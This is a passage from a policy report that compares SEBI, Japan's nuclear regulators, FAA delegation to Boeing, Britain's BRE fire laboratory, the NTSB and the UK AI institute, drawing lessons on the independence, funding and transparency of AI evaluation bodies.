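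The statute was still useful. Without one, the government might have closed TRAI after the first court battles, and operators could not have held it to a legal duty of transparency. No one can say which feature of TRAI's design did the most harm, because for most of its life it has had government funding, borrowed staff and leadership dominated by officials all at once. SEBI is a partial comparison, because it has dealt with the same governments and courts while collecting its own fees.

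## The record of India's securities regulator, SEBI

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises the country's stock exchanges, brokers, investment funds and listed companies. It recruits its own officers and funds itself through fees, whereas TRAI has relied on borrowed civil servants and a government grant. SEBI also has far more power, since it can write rules, investigate suspected breaches and punish violations.

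### Four years without a statute

The government set up SEBI in April 1988 without an act of Parliament. According to Jaitly and Shah, it was first run by Surendra Dave, Ravi Narain and Chitra Ramkrishna, a team from the state-owned Industrial Development Bank of India. Reformers hoped that people who understood markets would keep SEBI from turning into an ordinary government department.

In those years SEBI could study the market and propose rules, but it could not make a broker register, hand over records or pay a fine. The finance ministry still controlled new share issues, including their prices. SEBI gained legal powers in January 1992 through an ordinance, which Parliament replaced with the SEBI Act a few months later.

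That April, the press revealed that the broker Harshad Mehta had used money from banks to drive up share prices. A committee appointed by the central bank put the banks' exposure at about 40 billion rupees. SEBI was four years old and had yet to register its first broker. If the SEBI Act had been passed in 1988, it might have helped SEBI notice what was happening to share prices. But it would have solved only part of the problem, because the money came from the government bond market, where banks dealt with each other under the central bank's supervision.

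Like the UK institute, SEBI hired specialists before it had a statute. Its early years suggest that this is a good way to build expertise, but that a legislature may not grant the missing powers until there is a crisis.

### Career officers and government appointees

SEBI hires most of its officers through national examinations and promotes them from within. A ruling on a freedom-of-information request, *Appeal No. 6796 of 2026 filed by Unnikrishnan M S* (2026), gives SEBI's approved strength as 1,166 officers, of whom 1,030 were in post at the end of January 2026. About 12 per cent of posts were therefore empty, but SEBI was already recruiting for 135 of the 136 vacancies. The figures do not show how many officers leave each year, or whether the most skilled leave first.

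SEBI's career officers do not expect to go back to a ministry, so they have less reason than TRAI's borrowed staff to please one. They also have time to learn a complicated market. But a regulator can have good staffing figures and still have discontented staff. In August 2024 around 500 SEBI officers complained to the finance ministry about public humiliation and unrealistic targets. SEBI first said that outsiders had misled them, then withdrew the statement after a protest at its headquarters.

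The government appoints SEBI's leaders, often from among its own officials. Angel One's *SEBI Appoints KV Ramana Murty as its Fourth Whole-Time Member* notes that Murty had worked in the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and represented the government on SEBI's board. Another recent full-time member, Sandip Pradhan, had been a senior income tax investigator. Tuhin Kanta Pandey, who became chair in March 2025, came from the top post in the finance ministry. They may know a great deal about finance, but SEBI also supervises listed companies that the government owns.

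### Fees, fines and the surplus

SEBI's income reached 27.13 billion rupees in the financial year 2024–25, according to Angel One's *SEBI's FY25 Income Jumps 31% to ₹2,713 Crore* (2026). That is more than 13 times TRAI's annual spending. Annual fees were the largest source, at about 24 billion rupees, the financial news agency Informist Media reports. Brokers challenged SEBI's fees in court in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 2001.

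SEBI has not kept its fines since 2002, when Parliament removed penalties from its fund, according to Tax Management India's history of the SEBI Act. Companies can also pay to settle a case without admitting guilt, and SEBI passed 8.14 billion rupees from these settlements to the government in 2024–25. SEBI therefore has no financial reason to punish more firms, and an AI evaluator with any power to fine should have the same rule.

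SEBI also has a financial interest in more trading, even when the trading does people no good, because exchanges and brokers pay it fees based on turnover. It has acted against that interest, though this is only one case. In 2024 it published a study showing that 93 per cent of individual traders in futures and options had lost money over three years, and it then tightened the rules on options.

A bigger threat to the fund came from the government. Tax Management India's *Section 182* (2019) reproduces an amendment that would put a quarter of each year's surplus into a reserve capped at two years' spending. The rest of the surplus would go to the government, which would also have to approve SEBI's plans for capital spending, such as new computer systems.

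The Hindu reported that SEBI's staff association wrote to the prime minister, saying the transfer would give the government a reason to push fees up. The Wire reported that SEBI's chair, Ajay Tyagi, also asked the finance ministry to reconsider. Parliament passed the amendment anyway.

The surplus clause appears never to have taken effect. Under Tax Management India's *Section 181* (2019), the changes to the SEBI Act start only when the government announces a date. In January 2020 the Ministry of Finance (2020) announced one for the three sections that follow the surplus clause, but not for the clause itself. Choudhary, writing in Business Standard before that year's budget, described a continuing stand-off over the money. SEBI's accounts make it hard to believe the clause's starting date of 1 August 2019 given in Tax Management India's copy of the SEBI Act. SEBI's capital fund grew by 30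 per cent in 2024–25, to 72.35 billion rupees, which could hardly have happened if most of each surplus had gone to the government.

The government tried again in December 2025, when it introduced the Securities Markets Code, a bill to replace three older laws, with almost the same rule on the surplus. Tiwari and Dhoot reported in *New market code may constrain Sebi funding* (2025) that experts and market insiders worried about SEBI's future funding. Tyagi, by then retired, attacked the clause in his column *Impinging upon regulator's autonomy* (2025), which Vision IAS summarises in *Why capping Sebi's surplus risks weakening India's market regulator* (2025). He argued that fees exist to cover SEBI's costs, so SEBI should cut them if it collects too much, and that the government could take a single payment if a large surplus remained.

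The government has a reasonable point about the size of the fund, which came from compulsory charges. In 2023–24 SEBI had about 55 billion rupees in hand, enough to cover roughly five years' spending, and a surplus of about 10 billion on income of 20.75 billion. But the government would gain little by taking the surplus. Of that year's surplus, 2.5 billion would have gone into the reserve, if there was room, and 7.5 billion to the government. The central bank paid the government 2.69 trillion rupees the following year, more than 350 times as much.

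Even under the Code, SEBI could pay its running costs from fees before handing any money to the government, so it would be much less dependent than TRAI. The stronger objection, which its staff raised in 2019, is that a government that shares in the surplus has a reason to want higher fees and lower spending on supervision. An AI evaluator funded by a levy could avoid this problem if any surplus automatically reduced the next year's levy.

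### The National Stock Exchange case

SEBI writes rules, investigates breaches and imposes penalties, so experts on the market can handle a case from beginning to end. The telecom regulator, TRAI, by contrast, lost its power to settle disputes in 2000. Anyone SEBI punishes can appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court. Jaitly and Shah, who want investigators and judges kept apart, cite research showing that Indian regulators' orders often fail on appeal because of poor reasoning or unfair procedure.

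The best-known test of SEBI's investigators concerned the National Stock Exchange (NSE), India's largest exchange. NSE rented brokers space in its data centre to put their computers next to its own, a service called co-location. Until 2014, its system sent price updates to the brokers on each server in the order they had logged in. A broker who logged in first could see a new price a fraction of a second before the others and trade on it. Some brokers also connected to a backup server, which was faster because it was less busy.

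After a whistleblower wrote to SEBI in January 2015, SEBI told NSE to commission an outside forensic review, and NSE hired the accounting firm Deloitte. In April 2019 SEBI ordered NSE to give up 6.25 billion rupees plus interest for failing to ensure fair access, but did not find that it had committed fraud. In January 2023 the tribunal replaced that payment with one of 1 billion rupees for a lack of due diligence, and criticised SEBI for leaving so much of the investigation to NSE. In September 2024 SEBI dropped the remaining charge, that NSE and its former executives had colluded with a broker, for lack of evidence.

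Nearly ten years had passed since the first letter. SEBI had the legal power to inspect the exchange from the start, so lack of access cannot explain the delay. It probably lacked people who could quickly reconstruct what a trading system had done years earlier. SEBI also let the exchange hire its own examiner, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat, though nobody has shown that Deloitte's work was biased. AI institutes face the same problem if they accept a developer's account of an incident, or a report from a consultant the developer chose.

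India also had few people who understood modern exchanges, and the regulator and the industry both needed them, a shortage that AI testing shares. Narain and Ramkrishna, two of the three people who had led SEBI at its start, later ran NSE in turn, and both were among the executives whom SEBI accused and eventually cleared of collusion. They had left SEBI about two decades before the complaint, so their past there is weak evidence of favouritism.

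### The allegations against Madhabi Puri Buch

Madhabi Puri Buch, a former senior executive at ICICI Bank, joined SEBI's board in 2017 and in March 2022 became its first chair from the private sector. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, an American firm that bet on falls in share prices, accused her of a conflict of interest. SEBI was then investigating Hindenburg's earlier claims of fraud at the companies of the billionaire Gautam Adani. Hindenburg alleged that Buch and her husband had held stakes in an offshore fund structure that Adani's brother had also used, and suggested that this was why SEBI had, in its view, been reluctant to pursue the group.

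Buch and her husband denied wrongdoing. They said they had invested in 2015 as private citizens living in Singapore, because a childhood friend of her husband's managed the fund's investments. They sold in 2018, and the manager confirmed that the fund had never held Adani securities. Buch also rejected later allegations about consulting income and payments from her former employer. Hindenburg had a financial interest in damaging Adani, and SEBI had recently sent it a notice accusing it of breaking Indian rules.

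In May 2025 the Lokpal, India's anti-corruption ombudsman, dismissed the complaints against Buch. It found that they rested on assumptions and that no verifiable material supported them. By then she had completed her three-year term.

The decision cleared Buch of the corruption complaints but did not settle whether SEBI's rules let outsiders check for conflicts of interest. During the affair, SEBI had said that she had disclosed her holdings and stayed out of cases where she might have a conflict. When a campaigner asked for a list of those cases, SEBI replied that the information was not readily available and would take too many resources to collect. With a public register, SEBI could have answered much of the criticism within a day.

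In March 2025 SEBI's board commissioned an expert committee under Pratyush Sinha, a former head of the government's anti-corruption watchdog. Its report that November recommended that

- the chair, full-time members and most senior staff publish their assets and liabilities;
- the chair and full-time members follow the same investment limits as the staff, who already faced stricter ones;
- SEBI publish a summary of who withdrew from which matters;
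- a separate ethics office handle disclosures, with a protected channel for whistleblowers;
- former members and staff not appear before SEBI, or against it, for two years.

The board discussed the report in December 2025 and postponed its decision after staff raised privacy concerns. Those concerns are fair, since publishing an employee's entire wealth can expose their family to harassment. An AI evaluator would only need to publish senior staff's interests in AI companies and their suppliers, most importantly shares or options from a former employer, and every case from which someone withdrew.

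### What the Securities Markets Code would change

The Code deals with some of this. Under the present law, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Securities Markets Code, 2025*, only board members who are company directors must disclose a financial interest and stay out of the decision. The Code extends this requirement to every member and to any direct or indirect interest, including a family member's. It would also let the government remove a member who acquires an interest likely to prejudice the work.

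However, the government could still dismiss the chair or any member without giving a reason, with three months' notice or three months' pay, as it has been able to do since 1992. The chair therefore still has to consider the minister's wishes, even though SEBI has 72 billion rupees in the bank. India's competition law, by comparison, requires a Supreme Court inquiry before the government removes a member on grounds like a conflict of interest. PRS Legislative Research also points out that the Code leaves the method of appointment to government rules and bans the chair and full-time members from certain jobs for one year after they leave, while most comparable laws set a two-year ban.

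The Code would stop anyone who investigated a case from also judging it. In 2013, an expert commission had recommended that SEBI go further and have separate officers who only judge cases. The Code would instead allow the chair and full-time members to act as both investigators and judges, though not in the same case. If the chair judged a case, the chair could also sit on the board that reviewed the penalty. The Code would also limit appeals to listed kinds of order, which exclude, for example, SEBI's refusal to register a firm.

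A parliamentary committee reported on the bill, which had not yet become law, on 23 July 2026. *The Securities Markets Code, 2025* (Joseph, 2026), a summary of that report, says the committee wanted to restore the right to appeal against any order and put the main procedural protections into the statute. It also wanted to allow a year for investigations instead of 180 days, because most already take between a year and eighteen months. The summary lists no proposal to make the chair harder to dismiss. According to C4S Courses' *Securities Markets Code (SMC) Bill*, the committee kept the transfer of the surplus.

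### Has SEBI drifted towards central planning?

In a paper for the August 2026 India Policy Forum of the National Council of Applied Economic Research, Jaitly and Shah make the broader charge that SEBI and other Indian regulators engage in central planning, in which officials decide what firms sell and how they produce it. They think a regulator should correct market failures, such as companies hiding information from investors, and leave those decisions to firms. In their view, Indian regulators now control so much detail that private firms in finance and electricity look like parts of one large public enterprise.

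They blame the laws more than the people. Vague objectives and weak checks let officials use power arbitrarily, and even honest experts respond to those incentives. They want narrow goals, boards with a majority of private citizens, and a cost-benefit analysis for every new rule. They also warn against giving a regulator the job of developing its industry. C4S Courses reports that the parliamentary committee instead wanted the Code's preamble to name market development as an objective.

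Jaitly and Shah's main statistical evidence is a chart of how fast private non-financial firms added to fixed assets, such as factories and machines. Growth was strong between 1991 and 2011 and has been poor since. They concede that such changes always have many causes, and claim only that intrusive regulators are one of them.

The chart is weak evidence even for that. Indian banks spent much of the 2010s dealing with bad loans, and the pandemic followed. The chart's figures also include inflation, which was much higher around 2010 than in later years, so growth would have appeared to slow even if firms had bought the same amount of equipment. A better test would compare heavily regulated industries with lightly regulated ones, before and after their rules tightened. The research on failed appeals supports the complaint about arbitrary power more directly, although the cases that firms appeal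 may be worse than the rest.

SEBI's defenders can point to India's share listings. India had more new listings than any other country in 2025–26 and ranked third for the money they raised, according to News On AIR's *India retains top position globally in IPOs* (2026), which draws on SEBI's own annual report. Companies raised 8.4 per cent less through bonds, the first fall in four years. A growing economy would have produced many of those listings under any competent regulator, so these figures do not prove that SEBI's rules helped. Stronger evidence is that SEBI made the whole market complete share trades within one working day by January 2023, more than a year before the United States did. This detailed instruction about how firms should operate reduced the risk that a buyer or seller would fail to deliver.

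An AI evaluator that only tests and reports has little power to plan an industry, but the argument would apply if a government made its tests compulsory. Developers might then build their safeguards around those tests, and a mistake in one test would spread to every company.

### Which parts to copy

SEBI's permanent officers are probably its best feature for an AI institute to copy, though the NSE case shows that a career service can still lack a particular technical skill. An institute would also need to hire experienced specialists from industry and publish their interests from their first day.

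Fee income has done more for SEBI's independence than its statute, which lets the government dismiss the chair at will. But SEBI collects fees from a very large market, a protection that an AI evaluation institute funded by a few developers would lack. Such an institute would also need a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

An AI evaluation body should not copy SEBI's combination of rule-making, investigation and punishment. This combination has made SEBI powerful but not quick, and each new power has required another safeguard against misuse. An evaluation body can do most of its work with only a right of access and a duty to publish.

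## Case histories from nuclear, aviation and building-safety testing

Court rulings and annual accounts give only a partial view of how TRAI and SEBI worked. An official inquiry after a disaster can often compel a body to hand over its emails, test records and draft reports. Such inquiries have examined Japan's nuclear safety agency, the American aviation regulator and a British fire-testing laboratory. Technical examination was central to the work of all three, so in that respect they resemble an AI evaluation body more than the Indian regulators do.

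### Japan's nuclear safety agency

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected Japan's reactors and judged whether they were safe. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's offices every few years, so an inspector's next job could be promoting nuclear power.

There were early signs of trouble. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden cracks. Officials took two years to make this public and gave the engineer's name to TEPCO. In 2011 another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed that NISA had once asked it to find people to ask supportive questions at a public meeting about its Hamaoka plant.

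In March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission with the power to demand documents. The commission reported in July 2012 that TEPCO and NISA, the nuclear regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant. Regulators had also told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long blackout, and then asked the operators to write the justification. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of this until the commission used its legal powers.

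The commission called the accident man-made and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. This is one of the few cases that come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the commission found that the operators had lobbied to delay or weaken safety rules, and the rules stayed weak. The ministry also wanted the reactors to keep running, so industry and political pressure pushed NISA the same way, much as Laffont and Tirole's model predicts.

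Still, NISA's place in the ministry cannot be the whole explanation. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to double-check NISA's work, and it also failed to insist on protection against a long blackout.

### A new authority with the same source of data

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies in September 2012. The law that created it (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) places it under the environment ministry and gives its five members much stronger protection than SEBI's chair has. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint members, who serve five-year terms. Dismissing one for incapacity or misconduct requires the same consent, and the prime minister must first hear the authority's view. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator can be a member. The authority must also publish its rules on research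 donations from operators, a safeguard that an AI evaluation body could extend to gifts of computing time.

A "no-return" rule restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the government planned to apply it to only seven senior officials in an agency of 485. Parliament extended the rule to all staff but allowed exceptions for the first five years.

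The authority has ruled against operators in decisions that cost them a lot of money, and NISA had no comparable record of doing so. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner missed the deadline for building an antiterrorism facility. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

It has also made concessions. In 2023, over the objection of the member responsible for earthquakes, it agreed to remove the 60-year limit on reactors' lives from its own law. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, says the limit moved to a law under the economy ministry, which no longer counts some periods when a reactor was shut down. JAIF says the authority still examines each reactor after 30 years and every ten years after that. *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (Jiji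 Press, 2026) reports that the authority has since approved a plan to count the five-year deadline for antiterrorism facilities from when a reactor begins operating, which is later than before. Either change might be reasonable by itself. The authority can still inspect an old reactor and refuse to approve it, but the economy ministry now controls the simpler rule that would have closed it on a fixed date.

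A scandal at Hamaoka revealed a weakness that separating the authority from the economy ministry had not fixed. Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, and had to estimate the strongest shaking an earthquake could cause. It told the authority that it had generated 20 simulated earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average.

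Suppose, for example, that honestly chosen batches of waves average 1,000 in strength, and the company would prefer to design for 800. If it picks a wave of 800 and then finds 19 others that average 800, its preferred wave will match the average exactly, and the authority can check the arithmetic without finding anything wrong.

A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that workers felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. Chubu admitted in January 2026 that there might be a problem, more than a decade after it first applied to restart a Hamaoka unit. In September it withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations.

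The authority could have made the fraud much harder by fixing the 20 sets of conditions before Chubu ran any calculations, or by running the calculations itself. An AI evaluation body that lets a developer select which transcripts or test results to submit can be deceived in the same way, so it should draw the sample itself.

The authority also borrows staff from industry. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, says that employees of regulated companies and their subcontractors work in its licensing departments. They are not allowed to handle matters involving their own employer, but that rule would still let them assess a rival. CNIC accepts that they are only a small share of the authority's 1,064 staff, but their number has grown since 2012. CNIC gives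 no example of a decision that a borrowed employee distorted.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design. It has too few engineers to check each part, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff. Boeing still decided these employees' pay and promotion.

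Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

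The fullest American inquiry was the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but there is no record that any of them told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

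The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 Max crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that one of the committee's main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing's employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests as well as the company's.

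Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed with it about delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the practice was sound and that the FAA should keep using it. A more critical review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had not assessed the new software as a complete system, partly because Boeing had given the agency fragmented information.

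Giving all the work back to the FAA would not have solved everything. The House report describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later. The FAA's staff had done a competent analysis, but outsiders could not read it and question the decision to keep the planes flying.

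Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

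The results so far are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but it thought they could still do so through decisions on salaries and temporary lay-offs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is little evidence of whether the Act improved the approval of designs. Since September 2025, the FAA has again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, in alternate weeks. No inquiry has yet examined how the new rules work for a design that Boeing started after they came into force.

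AI developers already employ most of the people who know how to test their models, so a government with a small institute may be tempted to let those employees test on its behalf. The Boeing case suggests that the government should then at least have a say in their pay and promotion, and give them a direct way to report bad results to the institute.

### A laboratory with paying clients

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) began in 1921 as a government laboratory. The government privatised it in 1997, and it became a company owned by a charitable foundation. BRE still needed income, and it sold fire tests and advice to manufacturers while continuing to advise the government on fire safety.

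On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Apps's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* recounts that BRE had carried out key fire tests on two brands of insulation used on the tower, made by Celotex and Kingspan. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that Celotex's product had failed its first large test. For the second, in May 2014, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points on the rig, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, so readers would have thought the insulation had passed without them, and the inquiry found that BRE had been complicit.

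The inquiry also found that senior BRE staff had advised manufacturers on how to pass, and that BRE had sometimes put keeping existing customers ahead of rigour and public safety. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry as saying that privatisation had exposed the laboratory to "unscrupulous product manufacturers". Luke Bisby, a fire engineer and one of the inquiry's experts, had already identified privatisation as a clear factor, according to The Construction Index's *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings* (2022).

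The inquiry found poor conduct and a lack of scientific rigour in BRE's work on external walls from 1991, six years before the sale. The Construction Index therefore simplified the history when it later described BRE as utterly corrupted by commercialisation. The inquiry also criticised the government, which was one of BRE's clients, for limiting the advice it asked for and cutting some investigations short.

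The most serious example came in 2001, 16 years before the Grenfell Tower fire, when BRE tested several kinds of cladding for the government. Panels with the same kind of plastic core as those later used on the tower burned so violently that staff had to stop the test within minutes. BRE reported the result to the government, which neither published it nor tightened its guidance.

BRE also had official accreditation, which is supposed to assure customers that a laboratory is competent and impartial, but the inquiry found that the accreditation body's checks had lacked rigour. AI policymakers who want to license private testers should therefore ask who will inspect the testers' work, and whether the inspectors will watch tests or only read the laboratory's procedures.

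The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* notes that the regulator would report to one minister. In February 2025 the government accepted a single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a product would be reluctant to admit later that the product was dangerous. In January 2026 the government moved the existing regulator of tall buildings into a separate body as a first step towards the new regulator.

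The government's objection is a good reason to keep AI testing separate from decisions on whether companies may release their models. But that separation still leaves private laboratories testing for manufacturers, as BRE did. A regulator would have to choose the laboratory, or repeat some of its tests, to get the benefits of the Gujarat experiment.

### An investigator without a regulator's powers

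The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has one of the best reputations of any technical agency. It opened in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, so the board depended on a department it often needed to criticise. Congress passed a law in 1974 that separated the board from the department. The board now sends its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, which makes it easier for Congress to notice if the White House wants a cut.

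After a crash, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board take charge of the wreckage and invite the airline, the manufacturer, the FAA and others to help establish the facts. The companies contribute engineers who know the aircraft, but cannot send lawyers or take part in the board's analysis. The board opens a public file of evidence, votes on the probable cause and publishes a report. It can recommend changes but cannot order them, though the transportation secretary must reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days. A court hearing a claim for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

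This arrangement brings the board close to the companies. A RAND study in 2000 warned that firms facing lawsuits had a strong interest in steering an investigation, and recommended that the board rely more on outside experts. But the companies cannot choose their investigator or refuse to be investigated, and the board can summon witnesses and demand documents, so it has much less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a tester that depends on companies to grant access voluntarily.

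Publicity also helps investigators get information. In March 2024, during the investigation of a 737 MAX that had lost a panel, National Transportation Safety Board chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers involved. Boeing supplied the names the same day. The board's final report blamed Boeing and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective. An AI institute could likewise publish a list of the models it asked to test and each developer's answer.

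According to the board, more than 80 per cent of its recommendations have led to acceptable action. This is weak evidence of influence, because a board could achieve a high rate by asking only for easy changes. The board's habit of criticising the FAA in public is better evidence of independence.

That independence is now less secure. As the legal group Democracy Forward points out, the 1974 law lets a president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 the White House removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran until the end of 2026. Members of Congress complained in a letter to the president that he had given no reason and had left a vacancy while the board was handling nearly 1,250 American investigations (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Democracy Forward sued on Brown's behalf, and the case was still going on when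 the Senate voted 50–45 to fill the seat in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026).

The White House removed another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman was a Republican, so removals have not been limited to the opposing party. No more than three of the five members are supposed to come from the president's party. Fortune (2026) noted that Inman's departure left two members from each party, which allowed the president to choose a third Republican.

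Then, on 29 June, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces laws against companies. The NTSB does not enforce laws, so its members could argue that the ruling should not apply to them. But a country that wants to protect an AI evaluation body by limiting the grounds for firing its leaders should first check whether the country's courts will uphold those limits.

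In August the board's new vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on 2 October. The Senate had confirmed him for another term three months earlier, and the announcement gave no reason. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, pointed out that this would leave three members unless the Senate filled a seat in time, and the board cannot exercise its powers with fewer than three. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but a president could block findings without altering them if enough seats stayed empty to stop the board from voting.

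### Who held the unwelcome result

The cases differ on most of the features that a designer can choose.

| Body | Host | Who paid | Relationship with the companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | Ministry that promoted nuclear power | The state | Reviewed the operators' own analyses | Kept important exchanges with operators private |
| NRA | Environment ministry, with protected members | The state | Still relies on operators' data | Has a legal duty of openness |
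| FAA and Boeing's delegated staff | Transportation department | The state paid the FAA, and Boeing paid its delegated staff | Delegated staff worked for the applicant | Did not publish its estimate of future crashes |
| BRE after 1997 | Private company owned by a charity | Manufacturers and the government | Sold them tests and advice | Clients controlled the reports |
| NTSB | Independent agency | Congress | Companies help with the facts but cannot choose or pay the investigator | Must publish its reports |

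Neither public funding nor distance from government was enough to keep these bodies independent. NISA and the FAA were publicly funded but still deferred to industry, in roughly the way critics say the FDA has since it began collecting user fees. BRE became more dependent on manufacturers after it left the government.

The NTSB differs more clearly from the bodies that failed in that it publishes its findings. NISA knew about the tsunami risk five years before the meltdowns. The FAA had its estimate of further crashes before the second 737 MAX crashed, and the British government had the results of BRE's cladding test 16 years before the Grenfell fire. In each case the danger was documented, but the public could not read the documents. Publication might not have prevented the deaths, since ministers and companies can ignore a published warning, but it would have allowed residents, pilots and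 journalists to ask about the danger.

The NTSB usually starts work after a crash, when the public already wants answers and the board has the wreckage. An institute that tests AI models before release has to interest people in harm that has not happened yet, and the company may not have to give it the model. The NTSB is therefore a closer precedent for the AI incident investigator that some reformers want than for a pre-release testing institute.

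### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, so the testing bodies they examine are a biased sample. Suppose a country has 100 testing bodies, 80 of them inside ministries that promote the industry and 20 outside. If eight of the 80 and two of the 20 fail badly, the failure rate is 10 per cent for both. But someone who read only the inquiries would see that eight of the ten failures happened inside such ministries, and might wrongly conclude that bodies there are more likely to fail. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would also need to study the 90 bodies that did not fail, which public inquiries do not cover.

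The FAA delegated approval work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Delegation may have helped by freeing the FAA's engineers for harder problems, or better engines and training may have made flying safer despite delegation. The 737 MAX inquiries could not settle which explanation is right, because they examined one aircraft that failed and not the many that Boeing's delegated staff had approved without trouble.

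Hindsight adds a further bias, because investigators who know how a disaster ended can pick out the one memo that predicted it from thousands that predicted other things. NISA's staff in 2006 did not know which of many possible hazards would matter, which makes their inaction on the tsunami risk easier to understand but does not excuse asking the operators to write the justification for a weaker rule.

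The inquiries are still good evidence of how pressure works inside an examining body, since they rest on documents that no statistical study could obtain, but they are poor evidence of how often that pressure succeeds. The NTSB example has the same limitation, because people chose it as a model after it had earned its reputation, and few remember the investigation boards that had similar laws and achieved little.

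## AI institutes inside a government department: the UK and the EU

Nobody has held a public inquiry into an AI institute, so the evidence about these bodies comes from their own reports, ministers' letters and the press. More of this evidence covers the UK institute than any other. The UK institute has tested unreleased models since 2024, although no law gives it the right to see them.

### A fast start with the prime minister's backing

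In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. When Hogarth started in June, the technology department had one full-time researcher who specialised in the most advanced models. The taskforce recruited from universities and AI companies, and in November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned it into the AI Safety Institute. By 2025 the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

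The UK institute could hardly have hired so quickly if it had needed to wait for Parliament to pass a law. It still had no statute when it entered its fourth year in November 2026. SEBI, India's securities regulator, got its statute after four years.

Ministers can also change what the institute studies. At the launch in 2023, the government promised tests for risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humans losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the institute its present name and removed bias and freedom of speech from its list of topics. Kyle said its work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that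 he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and described the launch of a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

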